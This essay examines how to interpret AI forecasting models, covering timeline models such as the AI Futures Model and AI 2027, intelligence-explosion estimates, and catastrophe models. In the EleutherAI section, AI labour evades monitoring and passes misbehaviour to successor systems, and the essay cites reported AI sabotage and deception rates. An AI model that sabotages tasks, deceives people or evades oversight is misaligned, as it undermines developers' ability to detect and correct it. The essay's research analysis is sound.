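Suppose two models are equally credible, and one gives a 2% chance of strong shaking each year while the other gives 10%. Their average, 6%, is the right credence for next year. If strong shaking occurs in 12 of 100 years, a test of the average would reject it, because a yearly frequency of 6% produces 12 or more events only 1.7% of the time. But 12 events are unremarkable if the second model is right, and if one of the two models is right, the probability of 12 or more is 15%. The probability of 25 or more would be less than 1 in 100,000, so after 25 events we would have to reject both models.

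The proposal uses the average to guide bets and the spread to determine which observations would count against the modellers, because a single probability cannot do both. However, a wide enough spread can accommodate almost any outcome, so passing the test may provide little support for the model. The test also requires a series of comparable events, and somebody has to judge which events are comparable. An unprecedented event may have no such series, and Marzocchi and Montanari accept that only expert judgement is then left.

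Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are close to that situation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues published by the research organisation RAND in April 2026, compares models of AGI's arrival to early climate projections and pandemic planning, where the relevant events are too rare for forecasters to check their calibration regularly. No forecast of AGI's arrival has reached its target date, although some forecasters have a record on shorter-term questions. Sarma and colleagues warn that someone may be well calibrated on whether an AI system will exceed a given test score next year but poorly calibrated on when AI will match human abilities in general.

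They also point out that these forecasts affect what they predict, by attracting money and talent or by prompting regulation. A weather forecast doesn't change whether it rains, but a mayor who reads that a surge has a 58% probability may impose restrictions and prevent it. The absence of a surge would then count against the model, even if the model was right about what would have happened without the restrictions.

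## Models of the speed of AI development

Models of the speed of AI progress have no track record, so the people who build them have to judge how far to believe the results. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes both the distribution its model produces and what each of its forecasters believes after seeing it. The difference between the two is an estimate of the model's error by the people who know it best.

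### Three stages to superintelligence

The group released its AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model follows a leading AI company as AI takes over the company's own research:

1. AI learns to write code. This stage ends with an *Automated Coder*, which can replace the company's entire coding staff.
2. AI acquires *research taste*, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. This stage ends with a *Superhuman AI Researcher*, which makes all the human researchers obsolete.
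3. AI improves itself without human researchers. The main milestone is *superintelligence*, which exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

The same equations run through all three stages. In simplified form, they are

E = C × S

dS/dt = R × S^(1 − β)

Here C is the computing power used to train AI, S is software efficiency, and their product E, the *effective compute*, measures how capable the AI is. R is research effort, which depends on coding labour, research taste and the computing power available for experiments. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If R stayed constant, the growth rate of S would fall as S rose. But better AI also raises R, so progress can speed up or slow down. When the model uses the inputs of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, and only research taste improves,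 each doubling of the speed-up from AI takes less time than the one before in 38% of runs. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before.

Some inputs come from measurements. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their *time horizon*, the length of task (in the time a skilled human needs) that a system completes with a given probability. The model extrapolates the trend in time horizons to the horizon an Automated Coder would need. But nobody has measured that horizon, and the forecasters describe many of their inputs as intuitive guesses. For example, their 90% range for how many times faster research would go with unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201.

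The forecasters also linked the inputs for coding progress to those for research taste, instead of drawing them independently. Each forecaster enters his own distributions, so the input condition holds for him about as well as it can, but a reader has to decide whether to adopt those guesses.

### What the forecasters changed

Lifland did not adopt his model's output as his credence:

| | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's stated view |
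|---|---|---|
| Median date of the Automated Coder | late 2030 | mid 2032 |
| 90th percentile of that date | 2062 | 2085 |
| Superintelligence within 1 year of it | 26% | 30% |
| Superintelligence within 3 years of it | 43% | 60% |

He moved the date later mainly because the model probably has undiscovered limitations and mistakes, and because a shortage of training data could slow progress. He raised the chance of a fast third stage because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. AI companies could also switch to research that needs less computing power. Chip production takes longer to change than software, which may be why most of his increase falls between one and three years, where the probability rises from 17% to 30%.

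These are estimates of the first integral, the average difference between a person's credence and the model's probability. Lifland thinks the model is too fast before the Automated Coder and too slow after it, so widening its distributions as a general allowance for error would correct neither mistake.

His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo used the same model differently. With his inputs, it gave a median of 2029 for the Automated Coder. His intuition favoured an earlier date, but he thought the intuition was probably wrong and mostly went with the model. He then added a year out of caution, giving a stated median of 2030, and he also widened the distribution in both directions. He said he did not trust the model that much, but trusted no other single method more.

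Kokotajlo also reported results for a time horizon that grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time, rather than faster than exponentially. With his other inputs unchanged, this delays the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Shortening the doubling time to about four months, which fits the recent trend, brings the date forward to 2030. The choice of curve can therefore shift the date by much more than the year he added for caution.

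### The model behind AI 2027

The group published an earlier model in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. That model forecast when a *superhuman coder*, a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, would arrive. Its median for Lifland was December 2028, but his stated median was 2030.

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of it. One target was a curve that received about 40% of the probability in one version of the model. The time horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last. After n doublings, the time elapsed in months is

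4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1

As n grows, this approaches 45 months but never exceeds it. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. Suppose a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten working years, or about 20,000 hours, which was Lifland's central guess. The table shows how long the curve takes to get there from 15 minutes, and from the absurd starting point of 15 nanoseconds:

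| Each doubling is shorter by | From 15 minutes | From 15 nanoseconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73 months | 234 months |
| 5% | 51 months | 84 months |
| 10% | 37 months | 45 months |

With the 10% curve, a starting horizon 60 billion times shorter delays the superhuman coder by only eight months. The original model used exactly 10% in every run of this curve and exactly 15 minutes as the starting horizon. This in effect made both numbers part of the model's structure, so its spread of dates reflected no uncertainty about either.

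The forecasters gave two arguments for some curve of this kind. First, if AI eventually outperforms humans at tasks of every length, its time horizon must become infinite at a finite date. Second, they thought that going from one-week to one-year tasks takes few extra skills. titotal replied that infinitely many curves grow faster than an exponential, and that a year-long project needs experience that tutorials for short tasks do not provide. The first argument seems right, but it does not establish when the curve steepens, and the date of the superhuman coder depends on that.

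Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before publication and accepted parts of it, though he disagreed with titotal about method. In a revised version, he replaced the single 10% figure with a distribution. He also agreed to drop an argument that companies now release models sooner after training, because titotal had shown that this would make the underlying trend slower, not faster.

When the group presented its new model in December 2025, it reported that the old one had also ignored diminishing returns to software research, and that a bug had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. With median inputs, the forecast moved from January 2027 in the old model's faster-than-exponential version to December 2031 in the new model. The forecasters attribute about two of the five years to a smaller effect of AI on research and one year to including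 the computing power for experiments. Those three years came mostly from changes in the model's structure.

### The forecasts and the events of 2026

In 2026, both forecasters moved their dates earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, put Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder at mid 2028 and Lifland's at mid 2030. They now thought that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him.

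AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) also compared events with the AI 2027 scenario, and found that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the scenario's pace. *AI 2027 Tracker One Year of Predictions vs Reality*, by an outside observer who follows 53 of the scenario's predictions, found that most of those about capabilities were behind schedule too. For example, the scenario predicted a score of 85% on a programming test by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. By August 2026, AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

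That estimate appeared with a larger change to the model, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes. The change added two ways to set the capability an Automated Coder needs, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

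The present uplift is hard to measure, and the date is sensitive to it. In a survey, employees of the AI company Anthropic had reported an average uplift of 4, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. An uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the lowest plausible value, would lengthen it to 44 months.

All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent studies would be, because the methods share the same equations for computing power and research, and the same people chose the inputs. AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had already seen the simple uplift model's results.

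Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model was too confident. It gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and Halstead lowered these to 60% and 80%. Assuming a 20% chance that the model is inadequate, and probabilities of 20% and 40% for the two dates if it is, would give the same results.

Lifland and Kokotajlo still disagree despite having access to the same model. A reader commented on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their medians were no closer than before, and Lifland called the situation somewhat concerning. Someone who wants to defer to the group therefore has to choose between its members' views or combine them.

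The event condition also needs care because, since August, the forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance, on that assumption, that an Automated Coder will exist by some date, and a reader thinks there is a 25% chance that governments or companies will slow development enough to prevent that. The reader's credence should then be 45% (60% × 75%).

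### A result the model had thought improbable

In November 2026 the forecasts changed again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. From these estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive distribution had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

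They responded by keeping only the runs that matched the new estimate, which gave a median date of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the median moved later because the remaining runs had slower growth. Simple extrapolations without the full model mostly gave dates between late 2027 and mid 2028. All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development, which Lifland and colleagues urge them to do. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of one before 2029 at 50%.

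Selecting runs in this way is a form of Bayes' rule, and it is correct if the model's structure is right. But a result that had a low probability under the model is also evidence against the model. Suppose a reader thought there was a 20% chance that the model was inadequate, and that a speed-up of 1.7 had a probability of 20% if the model was inadequate and 4% if it was adequate. After learning of the speed-up, she should raise the chance that the model is inadequate to 56%. The selected runs all match the present, but they still use the equations that gave it a low probability. Matching them to exactly 1.7 also leaves out METR's wide uncertainty.

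Lifland and colleagues looked for what went wrong, including structural faults, but reached no firm conclusions. They sensibly base their stated views partly on the simpler extrapolations, although several of these depend on the same METR estimate or on companies' reports about themselves.

The new dates do not show that the December 2025 forecast was badly calibrated. Lifland's 10th percentile for the Automated Coder was then mid 2027, so he already gave some probability to an arrival this early. Neither milestone has been reached, so the evidence so far is about the speed of progress, not the dates.

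### Years of progress in one year

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden study what happens after AI has fully automated AI research, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They imagine a company that can replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company's computing power stays fixed, so all progress comes from better software. Three inputs mainly determine the results:

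| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits | 6 to 16 factors of ten | |

The computer draws each input from a log-uniform distribution. The time the software needs to double in efficiency changes by a factor of 2^(p(1/r − 1)) from one doubling to the next, where p accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If p is 0.5, each doubling takes about 6% less time than the last when r is 1.2, and about 9% more when r is 0.8. The model also lowers r after every doubling, until progress stops at the limit.

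In 57% of runs, the company achieves more than three years of AI progress, at the recent rate, within one year. In 18% of runs, it achieves more than ten.

The range for the initial speed-up would give nearly the same shares on its own. The model assumes that half of recent progress came from software, so making three years of overall progress in one year requires software to improve at six times its recent pace, and making ten years of progress requires twenty times. If the pace never changed after the initial jump, 60% of draws would reach three years of progress in one year and 17% would reach ten. Evidence for the speed-up includes a survey of five researchers, whose estimates for overall progress ranged from 2 to 20 times.

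Widening the range for the speed-up to 1 to 64 times would leave the median at 8 but raise the share of draws that reach twenty times from 17% to 28%. If the range stayed at 2 to 32 but the distribution were flat in the speed-up itself, the share would be 40%.

Forethought also assumes that AI progress reaches its limits after 6 to 16 factors of ten, which it equates with 6 to 16 years of progress. No run can therefore compress thirty years of progress into one. The paper concludes that this won't happen without a major change in how AI works. That may be true, but the absence of such runs isn't evidence for it, because the input range excludes them. Davidson and Houlden say their estimate of the limits involves a fair amount of guesswork.

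They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers". They do consider its rougher conclusion meaningful, which is that progress could easily become three times as fast over a year and might become ten times as fast. It is doubtful that the model meets the structure condition, because it leaves out both growth in computing power, which would speed progress up, and the possibility that progress stalls soon after full automation. The 60% is also conditional on AI research having been automated and on nobody pausing to check for safety or legal risk, so it is not the probability that such a year will occur.

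### Six inputs and a threshold

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with fixed computing power and a fixed number of human researchers. The paper calls this a *software intelligence explosion*. In its model, AI has to learn new research tasks fast enough, or the tasks that only humans can do will hold everything up. It also has to become efficient fast enough at the tasks it can already do, or the fixed computing power will have to cover too many of them. An explosion occurs only if two ratios both exceed 1:

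efficiency returns = gᵥ/gᵣ

capability returns = k × s × gₕ/((1 − σ) × gᵣ)

Tadepalli draws the six inputs independently, 200,000 times. A growth rate of 0.69 in the table means a doubling every year.

| Input | Baseline | Range | Sobol index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency, gᵥ | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | 0.45 |
| Growth of research staff, gᵣ | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | 0.11 |
| Growth of time horizons, gₕ | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | 0.00 |
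| Share of horizon growth due to software, s | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | 0.01 |
| How quickly long tasks become rarer, k | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | 0.02 |
| How well some tasks can substitute for others, σ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | 0.02 |

At the baseline, the capability returns are 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, but the efficiency returns are only 1.07. Capability returns exceed 1 in 85% of draws, efficiency returns in 56%, and both in 49%. Tadepalli says the 49% is "not the probability" of an explosion, only a share of draws from ranges that span the published evidence.

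The *Sobol index* in the last column is the share of the variance in the outcome that would disappear, on average, if that input were known exactly. Each draw counts as 1 if it is an explosion and 0 otherwise, so the variance is 0.49 × 0.51, or 0.25. Learning the growth of efficiency would reduce it by 45%, to about 0.14. No draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth are explosions, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. Learning all five other inputs together would remove only 24% of the variance. The remaining 31% depends on how efficiency combines with the other inputs, so learning only efficiency or only the other five would not remove it.

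This is a good reason to measure efficiency better, which is Tadepalli's main conclusion. It also shows how much the 49% depends on the treatment of a few conflicting studies. The efficiency distribution pools four estimates. The most relevant to the model is 1.17 a year, for the fall in the computing power required to run AI at a fixed level of performance. Using it alone would raise the efficiency returns to 1.36. Using only the lowest estimate, 0.09, would reduce them to 0.10 and make an explosion look almost impossible.

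Sobol indices also rank only the inputs that a model contains. Computing power for experiments, which Tadepalli considers one of the biggest potential bottlenecks, does not appear in the equations and so has no index. The model also excludes an explosion driven by AI with better research taste than any human's, which is central to the AI Futures Model. A reader has reason to put her credence below 49% if she expects a shortage of computing power for experiments to slow AI research, and above 49% if she expects AI to develop superhuman research taste.

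## Models of AI catastrophe and what their percentages mean

Forecasts of how fast AI will improve don't establish whether people will stay in control of it. Carlsmith estimated the risk of losing control by multiplying judgements about six steps. Some newer models simulate the struggle for control over time. In 2026 David Johnston of EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, published one in which people keep misbehaving AI under control in 35% of the simulated worlds. A reader could easily read the other 65% as the probability of an AI catastrophe.

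### Two pools of AI labour

Johnston's model tracks the labour that goes into building the next generation of AI. Johnston estimates that humans still do about five times as much of this work as AI, but AI's share keeps growing. The model divides AI labour into two pools. *Cooperative* labour helps people to oversee and correct the systems it builds, and *uncooperative* labour produces systems that are harder to oversee. Both tend to produce more of their own kind. One AI system can contribute to both pools because Johnston counts labour by task. A system that misbehaves in 5% of its tasks adds 5% of its labour to the uncooperative pool.

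A few rates determine which pool wins. *Leakage* is the fraction of cooperative labour's output that turns out uncooperative by accident, for example through a flaw in training. Johnston's central estimate is 6.2%. *Self-propagation* is how well uncooperative labour reproduces itself compared with cooperative labour. The central estimate is 1, meaning equally well. Developers look for misbehaviour and fix what they find. Johnston assumes they currently notice half of it and have fixed 28%. Uncooperative labour also works on evading detection, and Johnston assumes a unit of it is twice as effective at this as a unit of cooperative labour is at monitoring.

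Suppose AI already does nearly all the work and 5% of its labour is uncooperative. Out of every 100 units of new labour, cooperative AI produces 95, of which 6.2%, or 5.9 units, turn out uncooperative. Uncooperative AI produces the other 5, which are all uncooperative. Developers' fixes stop 28% of these 10.9 uncooperative units, which leaves 7.8. The uncooperative share therefore grows from 5% to about 8% in the next generation.

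In Johnston's equations, the uncooperative share would settle at about 16% if the fraction fixed stayed at 28%. But a larger uncooperative pool does more to evade detection and leaves less cooperative labour to look for it, so the fraction fixed falls to about 19% and the uncooperative share settles at about 25%. With central estimates throughout, that share passes 10% roughly 1.4 years after AI labour catches up with human labour.

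The model measures time by the growth of AI labour, so a faster takeoff changes the dates but not the final share. Calculating that share therefore doesn't require answering the questions that timeline models are used to study.

### Seven ranges and a filter

The central path is a single run. To allow for uncertainty, EleutherAI drew seven parameters independently:

| Parameter | Range | How the draws are spread | Central value |
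|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage from AI labour | 0.006 to 0.22 (82% of draws) or 0.22 to 0.95 (18%) | evenly over the logarithm | 0.062 |
| Leakage from human labour | 0.045 to 0.085 | evenly over the logarithm | 0.062 |
| Advantage of evasion over monitoring | 0.73 to 5.48 | evenly over the logarithm | 2 |
| Self-propagation | 0.85 to 1.35 | evenly | 1 |
| Fraction of misbehaviour noticed today | 0.30 to 0.90 | evenly | 0.5 |
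| Fraction noticed in the long run | 0.05 to 0.95 | evenly over the log odds | 0.5 |
| AI's skill at monitoring compared with humans' | 1/3 to 3 | evenly over the logarithm | 1 |

A filter then removed every draw in which the fraction noticed was currently changing by more than 10 percentage points a year. This weakly links the present value to the long-run value, much as the day-20 count linked starting numbers to growth rates in the outbreak. Doubling the limit to 20 points hardly changed the results.

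With 900 draws, the 35% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which is precise enough. The ranges are harder to accept as anyone's credences. Johnston calls the uniform distributions crude and chose them because they are simple and cover the estimates broadly. Johnston added the range of very high leakage to keep worlds in which alignment is very hard "in play without letting them dominate", and set its 18% weight by hand.

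The weight given to very high leakage matters because every draw in that range fails. Even if developers noticed 95% of misbehaviour forever and self-propagation were at the bottom of its range, a leakage of 0.22 would leave the uncooperative share near 19%. The successful draws, 35% of the total, therefore all come from the other 82%, so the success rate there is 35/82, or about 43%. Someone who gives very high leakage a weight of 5% would get an overall success rate of about 41% instead of 35%, and someone who gives it 40% would get about 26%.

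The shape of the leakage distribution within its main range matters even more. With the other six parameters at their central values, the uncooperative share stays below 10% if leakage is below about 0.03. Leakage is below that value in 37% of all draws, so its distribution alone gives nearly the reported 35%. If the draws in the main range were spread evenly over leakage instead of its logarithm, only about 9% would be below 0.03.

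There is little evidence for choosing between these. Johnston inferred the 6.2% from reported rates of misbehaviour, such as Gemini models' sabotage in 2–3% of simulated coding and research tasks, and from the assumption that leakage and repair are now in balance. The calculation also assumes that all misbehaviour can spread to later systems, which Johnston says is mostly untrue today but expects to become more true. If only a tenth of misbehaviour could spread this way, leakage would be 0.0062, at the bottom of the sampled range, and the uncooperative share would end at about 1.5%. A reader who finds that fraction plausible should give success much more weight than it has in the runs.

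Other uncertain numbers do not vary between runs. The speed at which developers fix known problems is always 1.27, although the company reports behind it gave values from 1.1 to 2.0. Self-propagation below 0.7 would keep the central path under 10%, but no values below 0.85 are sampled.

Independence is doubtful too, because AI that is good at evading monitors may also be good at influencing its successors. If success requires several inputs to be favourable at once, such a link can improve the outlook by raising the share of worlds that succeed, as linked steps raised the average product in Carlsmith's chain.

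### Rates that never change

In the main runs, each world keeps the same leakage and self-propagation forever. In an appendix, EleutherAI let both fluctuate, as they might if uncooperative AI found a new way to spread and developers later blocked it. Moderate fluctuations lowered the share of successful worlds from 35% to 29%, or to 25% if extreme swings were more common. Larger fluctuations lowered it to 27% and 20%, respectively.

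Fluctuations do more harm than good because the uncooperative pool may grow large enough during a bad spell to stay large, whereas leakage soon rebuilds it after a good spell.

This one structural change moves the result by up to 15 percentage points, and others could move it in either direction. For example, the model assumes that developers never "correct" cooperative labour by mistake, that the number of human researchers stays constant, and that alignment doesn't get harder as AI becomes more capable. *AI 2027* assumes nearly the opposite about alignment, with one generation of AI roughly cooperative and the next working against its developers. Johnston represents this as a jump in leakage to 0.9, but suspects that leakage changes too little in the EleutherAI model and too much in the scenario. At 0.9, developers would need to become about 30 times as productive at both monitoring and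 fixing to hold the uncooperative share just above 10%.

### What counts as failure

A world fails in this model if more than 10% of AI labour ends up uncooperative, a threshold Johnston calls "somewhat arbitrary". In about 12% of the failing worlds, the uncooperative share settles between 10% and 20%, so raising the threshold to 20% would increase the share of successful worlds from 35% to about 43%.

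Neither line marks a catastrophe. Uncooperative behaviour includes anything that a good enough later audit would flag as undesirable, if the behaviour tends to reproduce itself. A world where 12% of AI labour cuts corners and passes the habit on would count as a failure, though people might live with it for a long time. Above 10% the model also becomes less informative, because it leaves out what would matter in an open struggle. For example, a large uncooperative pool might attack the cooperative one, or alarmed companies might move money from building AI to controlling it.

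The horizon is also unusually long. EleutherAI continued each run until AI labour had grown by a factor of about 10⁹⁵, which is a reasonable way to find where the run settles. But some worlds cross the threshold only after a very long time, so the share that eventually cross it is not the probability of crossing it in the next ten years.

The evidence condition fails because the model holds policy fixed. In every run, developers devote the same effort to safety whatever they observe, and Johnston says the results are predictions only under that assumption. A reader who knows about proposed laws, or who expects companies to react when misbehaviour rises, has evidence that no run includes. On the central path, tripling monitoring effort would keep the uncooperative share below 10%, so such a reaction could determine the outcome.

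The simulated worlds give some idea of how to respond to news. Of the worlds where observed misbehaviour is no higher than today's when AI labour catches up with human labour, 60% succeed, compared with 29% of those where it has risen. When AI labour reaches five times human labour, the corresponding figures are 79% and 22%. But low observed misbehaviour is never conclusive, because for every successful path in the sample there is a failing one whose observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of the successful path's indefinitely.

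### One successful check

Johnston's model has passed one check against data. It implies that newer audits will find more misbehaviour in the same AI system, because detection methods improve while the system stays the same. In its reports on successive AI models, Anthropic rescores several older ones with newer versions of an auditing tool called Petri, and the misbehaviour scores for a given AI model tend to rise.

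This only weakly supports the 35%. Nearly anyone who thinks auditing improves would expect the same result, including people who think misbehaviour never spreads from one generation of AI to the next. The newer audits also used different AI models as judges, and a stricter judge could raise the scores even if the audits found nothing new.

A riskier prediction is that, if policy doesn't change, observed misbehaviour will start to rise faster as AI takes over more of the work. So far, one of the series behind the estimates has fallen, with OpenAI's reported rate of deception dropping from about 4.8% for an older model to 1.6% for a newer one. If misbehaviour did start to rise faster, and there were evidence that AI systems were passing it on to their successors, that would be much harder to explain without something like Johnston's uncooperative pool.

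### From 65% to a credence

Someone who wants a credence in catastrophe can start from the 65% of simulated worlds that fail, but also needs numbers that the simulation does not supply: the chance of catastrophe in a world that fails and in one that doesn't, the chance that the model is adequate, and the chance of catastrophe if it isn't. In the table, every input except the 65% is invented.

| | First reader | Second reader |
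|---|---|---|
| Worlds that end above the 10% line (from the runs) | 65% | 65% |
| Chance of catastrophe above the line (invented) | 40% | 80% |
| Chance of catastrophe below the line (invented) | 0% | 0% |
| Risk if the model is adequate | 26% | 52% |
| Chance that the model is adequate (invented) | 50% | 80% |
| Outside-model probability (invented) | 10% | 30% |
| Credence in catastrophe | 18% | 48% |

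The first reader calculates 0.5 × 26% + 0.5 × 10% = 18%, and the second calculates 0.8 × 52% + 0.2 × 30%, or about 48%. Both accept the same simulation result, but neither arrives at a figure near 65%.

The invented numbers also affect the readers' credences more than the simulation's disputed inputs do. Reducing the weight on very high leakage to 5% would lower the share of failing worlds to 59%, and assuming the largest fluctuations would raise it to 80%. Across that range, the first reader's credence moves only from 17% to 21%. Most of the difference between her credence and the second reader's comes from her opinions about the model and about what happens above the line.

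Like the hospital manager with her restrictions, she should count each consideration only once. If she lowers the 40% because she expects governments to step in, she should not also change the outside-model probability for the same reason.

### Tracing a 75%

In November 2026 the economist Li Gan published two papers with a much higher figure. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies racing to develop AI. The company that arrives first is more likely to win the leading commercial position, but a catastrophe caused by any one of them ruins all three. At full speed, the race lasts 18 months and has a 75% probability of ending in catastrophe.

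The danger per month is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

F is the AI's capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The first term in the brackets is the danger of having such a system, and the second is the danger of training a stronger one. Safety knowledge reduces both. Adding up λ over the whole race gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

Nobody has measured h or k. Gan chose a shape for them and then scaled them until H was ln 4, or about 1.39, because the target was 75% and 1 − e^(−1.39) is 75%. Scaling them to an H of 0.29 would have made the same equations return 25%. The 75% is an input, so the model provides no evidence for it. The model also has no input distributions, so the 75% is not a share of simulation runs.

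Gan says this openly and describes the numbers as a scenario, not estimates. The target comes from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 essay about rules that would slow AI development. One of its proposals is that independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. To illustrate this, the essay gives figures the assessors might report: a takeoff of a year and a half, a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover at full speed, and about 40% under the proposed rules. The forecasters introduce these figures "for the sake of example" and say they are highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

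The 75% therefore came from an example of how a regulation might work, in which fictional assessors gave it as their opinion. Three months later it appeared in an economics paper alongside fitted parameters given to six decimal places. Gan notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave the same figure for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. The paper's equations give the number no further support, though Greenblatt's judgement is a reason to take it more seriously.

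### Comparing policies

Gan built the model to compare policies, and a comparison may hold even if nobody knows the level of risk. One can test this by changing the inputs and checking whether the conclusion changes. Gan treats 75% as the top of a range and repeats the main calculations with 25%, the probability that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100.

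The companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), examines how long two rival countries could keep an agreement to pause AI development, and gives another result to test. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats needs less and less time to catch up or pull ahead, and the other has less time to respond. The last row of the table shows when both countries would be willing to pay for enough monitoring to prevent this, if they faced the scenario's own risks.

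| | Full-speed risk of 75% | Full-speed risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if three companies race (the input) | 75% | 25% |
| Risk under a common speed limit | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Part of the difference due to the contest for first place | 65% | 44% |
| When an agreement to pause can hold | months 6.1 to 10.4 | until month 0.1 |

In both columns a common speed limit is much safer than a race, but only in the left column does the contest for first place explain most of the difference. (The figures in that row are averages of two calculations, because the result depends on whether one removes the contest before or after the companies' disregard for the risk they impose on one another.) The dates for an agreement do not hold up. At 75%, a country's threat to resume development is not credible during the first six months, because a race would be too dangerous even as a response to cheating. At 25%,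 the threat is credible from the start, but avoiding a race is worth less, and the monitoring soon costs more than it saves.

Even the result that holds up depends on another number from the same worked example. Gan fitted the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would lower the risk from 75% to the assessors' imagined 40%. Each month of safety research then reduces all later danger by about 8%. For the 25% case, Gan assumed that the pause would lower the risk to 10%, which is the same proportional cut in cumulative hazard. Both columns are therefore based on the assumption that slowing down helps a great deal. If safety research were completely unproductive, more time would only mean longer exposure to dangerous AI, and the model would produce no slowdown, either among racing companies or under a common rule. The common rule still does better in other checks, with higher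 and lower productivity and with takeoffs of 9 to 36 months.

Changing a model's structure can reverse a comparison between policies that holds under many changes to its inputs. AI Futures Project suggests that companies might use only models at least nine months old for AI research, or stay under a limit on monthly risk. When Gan models a single leading country, rules of these two kinds lower that country's risk of causing a catastrophe. When the model includes a rival country, the rules raise global risk, because they slow the leader mainly near the end of the race, when AI is very capable and the rival can catch up. A one-country model can't show this effect, whatever its parameters.

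EleutherAI's model supports a comparison between faster repair and better monitoring that depends less on particular numbers. Developers can fix only the misbehaviour they have noticed. On the central path, fixing known problems about six times as fast would bring the uncooperative share just below 10%, but however fast developers work, it stays near 8%. Tripling the monitoring effort also brings it below 10%, by finding problems developers would otherwise miss. The exact multiples depend on Johnston's estimates, but the existence of a limit on what repair can achieve without better monitoring does not. A company could partly escape that limit with precautions that also work on undetected misbehaviour, such as restricting what its AI systems can access.

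### The dispute over the percentages

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not use such probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic.

One way to justify a probability of AI catastrophe is to point to similar events. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but nothing resembles human extinction through AI closely enough to support such an estimate. People have proposed animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from either whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

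Another way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe is to deduce it from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids, using physics and data from thousands of small impacts to estimate how often a large one will strike. AI risk depends on technical progress and how people govern it, for which there is no comparable theory.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds after months of discussion.

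A good record on other questions does not show whom to believe, because mistakes about rare events barely affect scores. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know every true probability, one of whom never goes below 1%. If the two forecast different events, identifying the better one by Brier score with 95% reliability would take about a trillion forecasts. That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because if both forecast the same events, luck affects them almost equally and something like 100,000 forecasts would be enough. But nobody will make even that many forecasts about comparable catastrophes.

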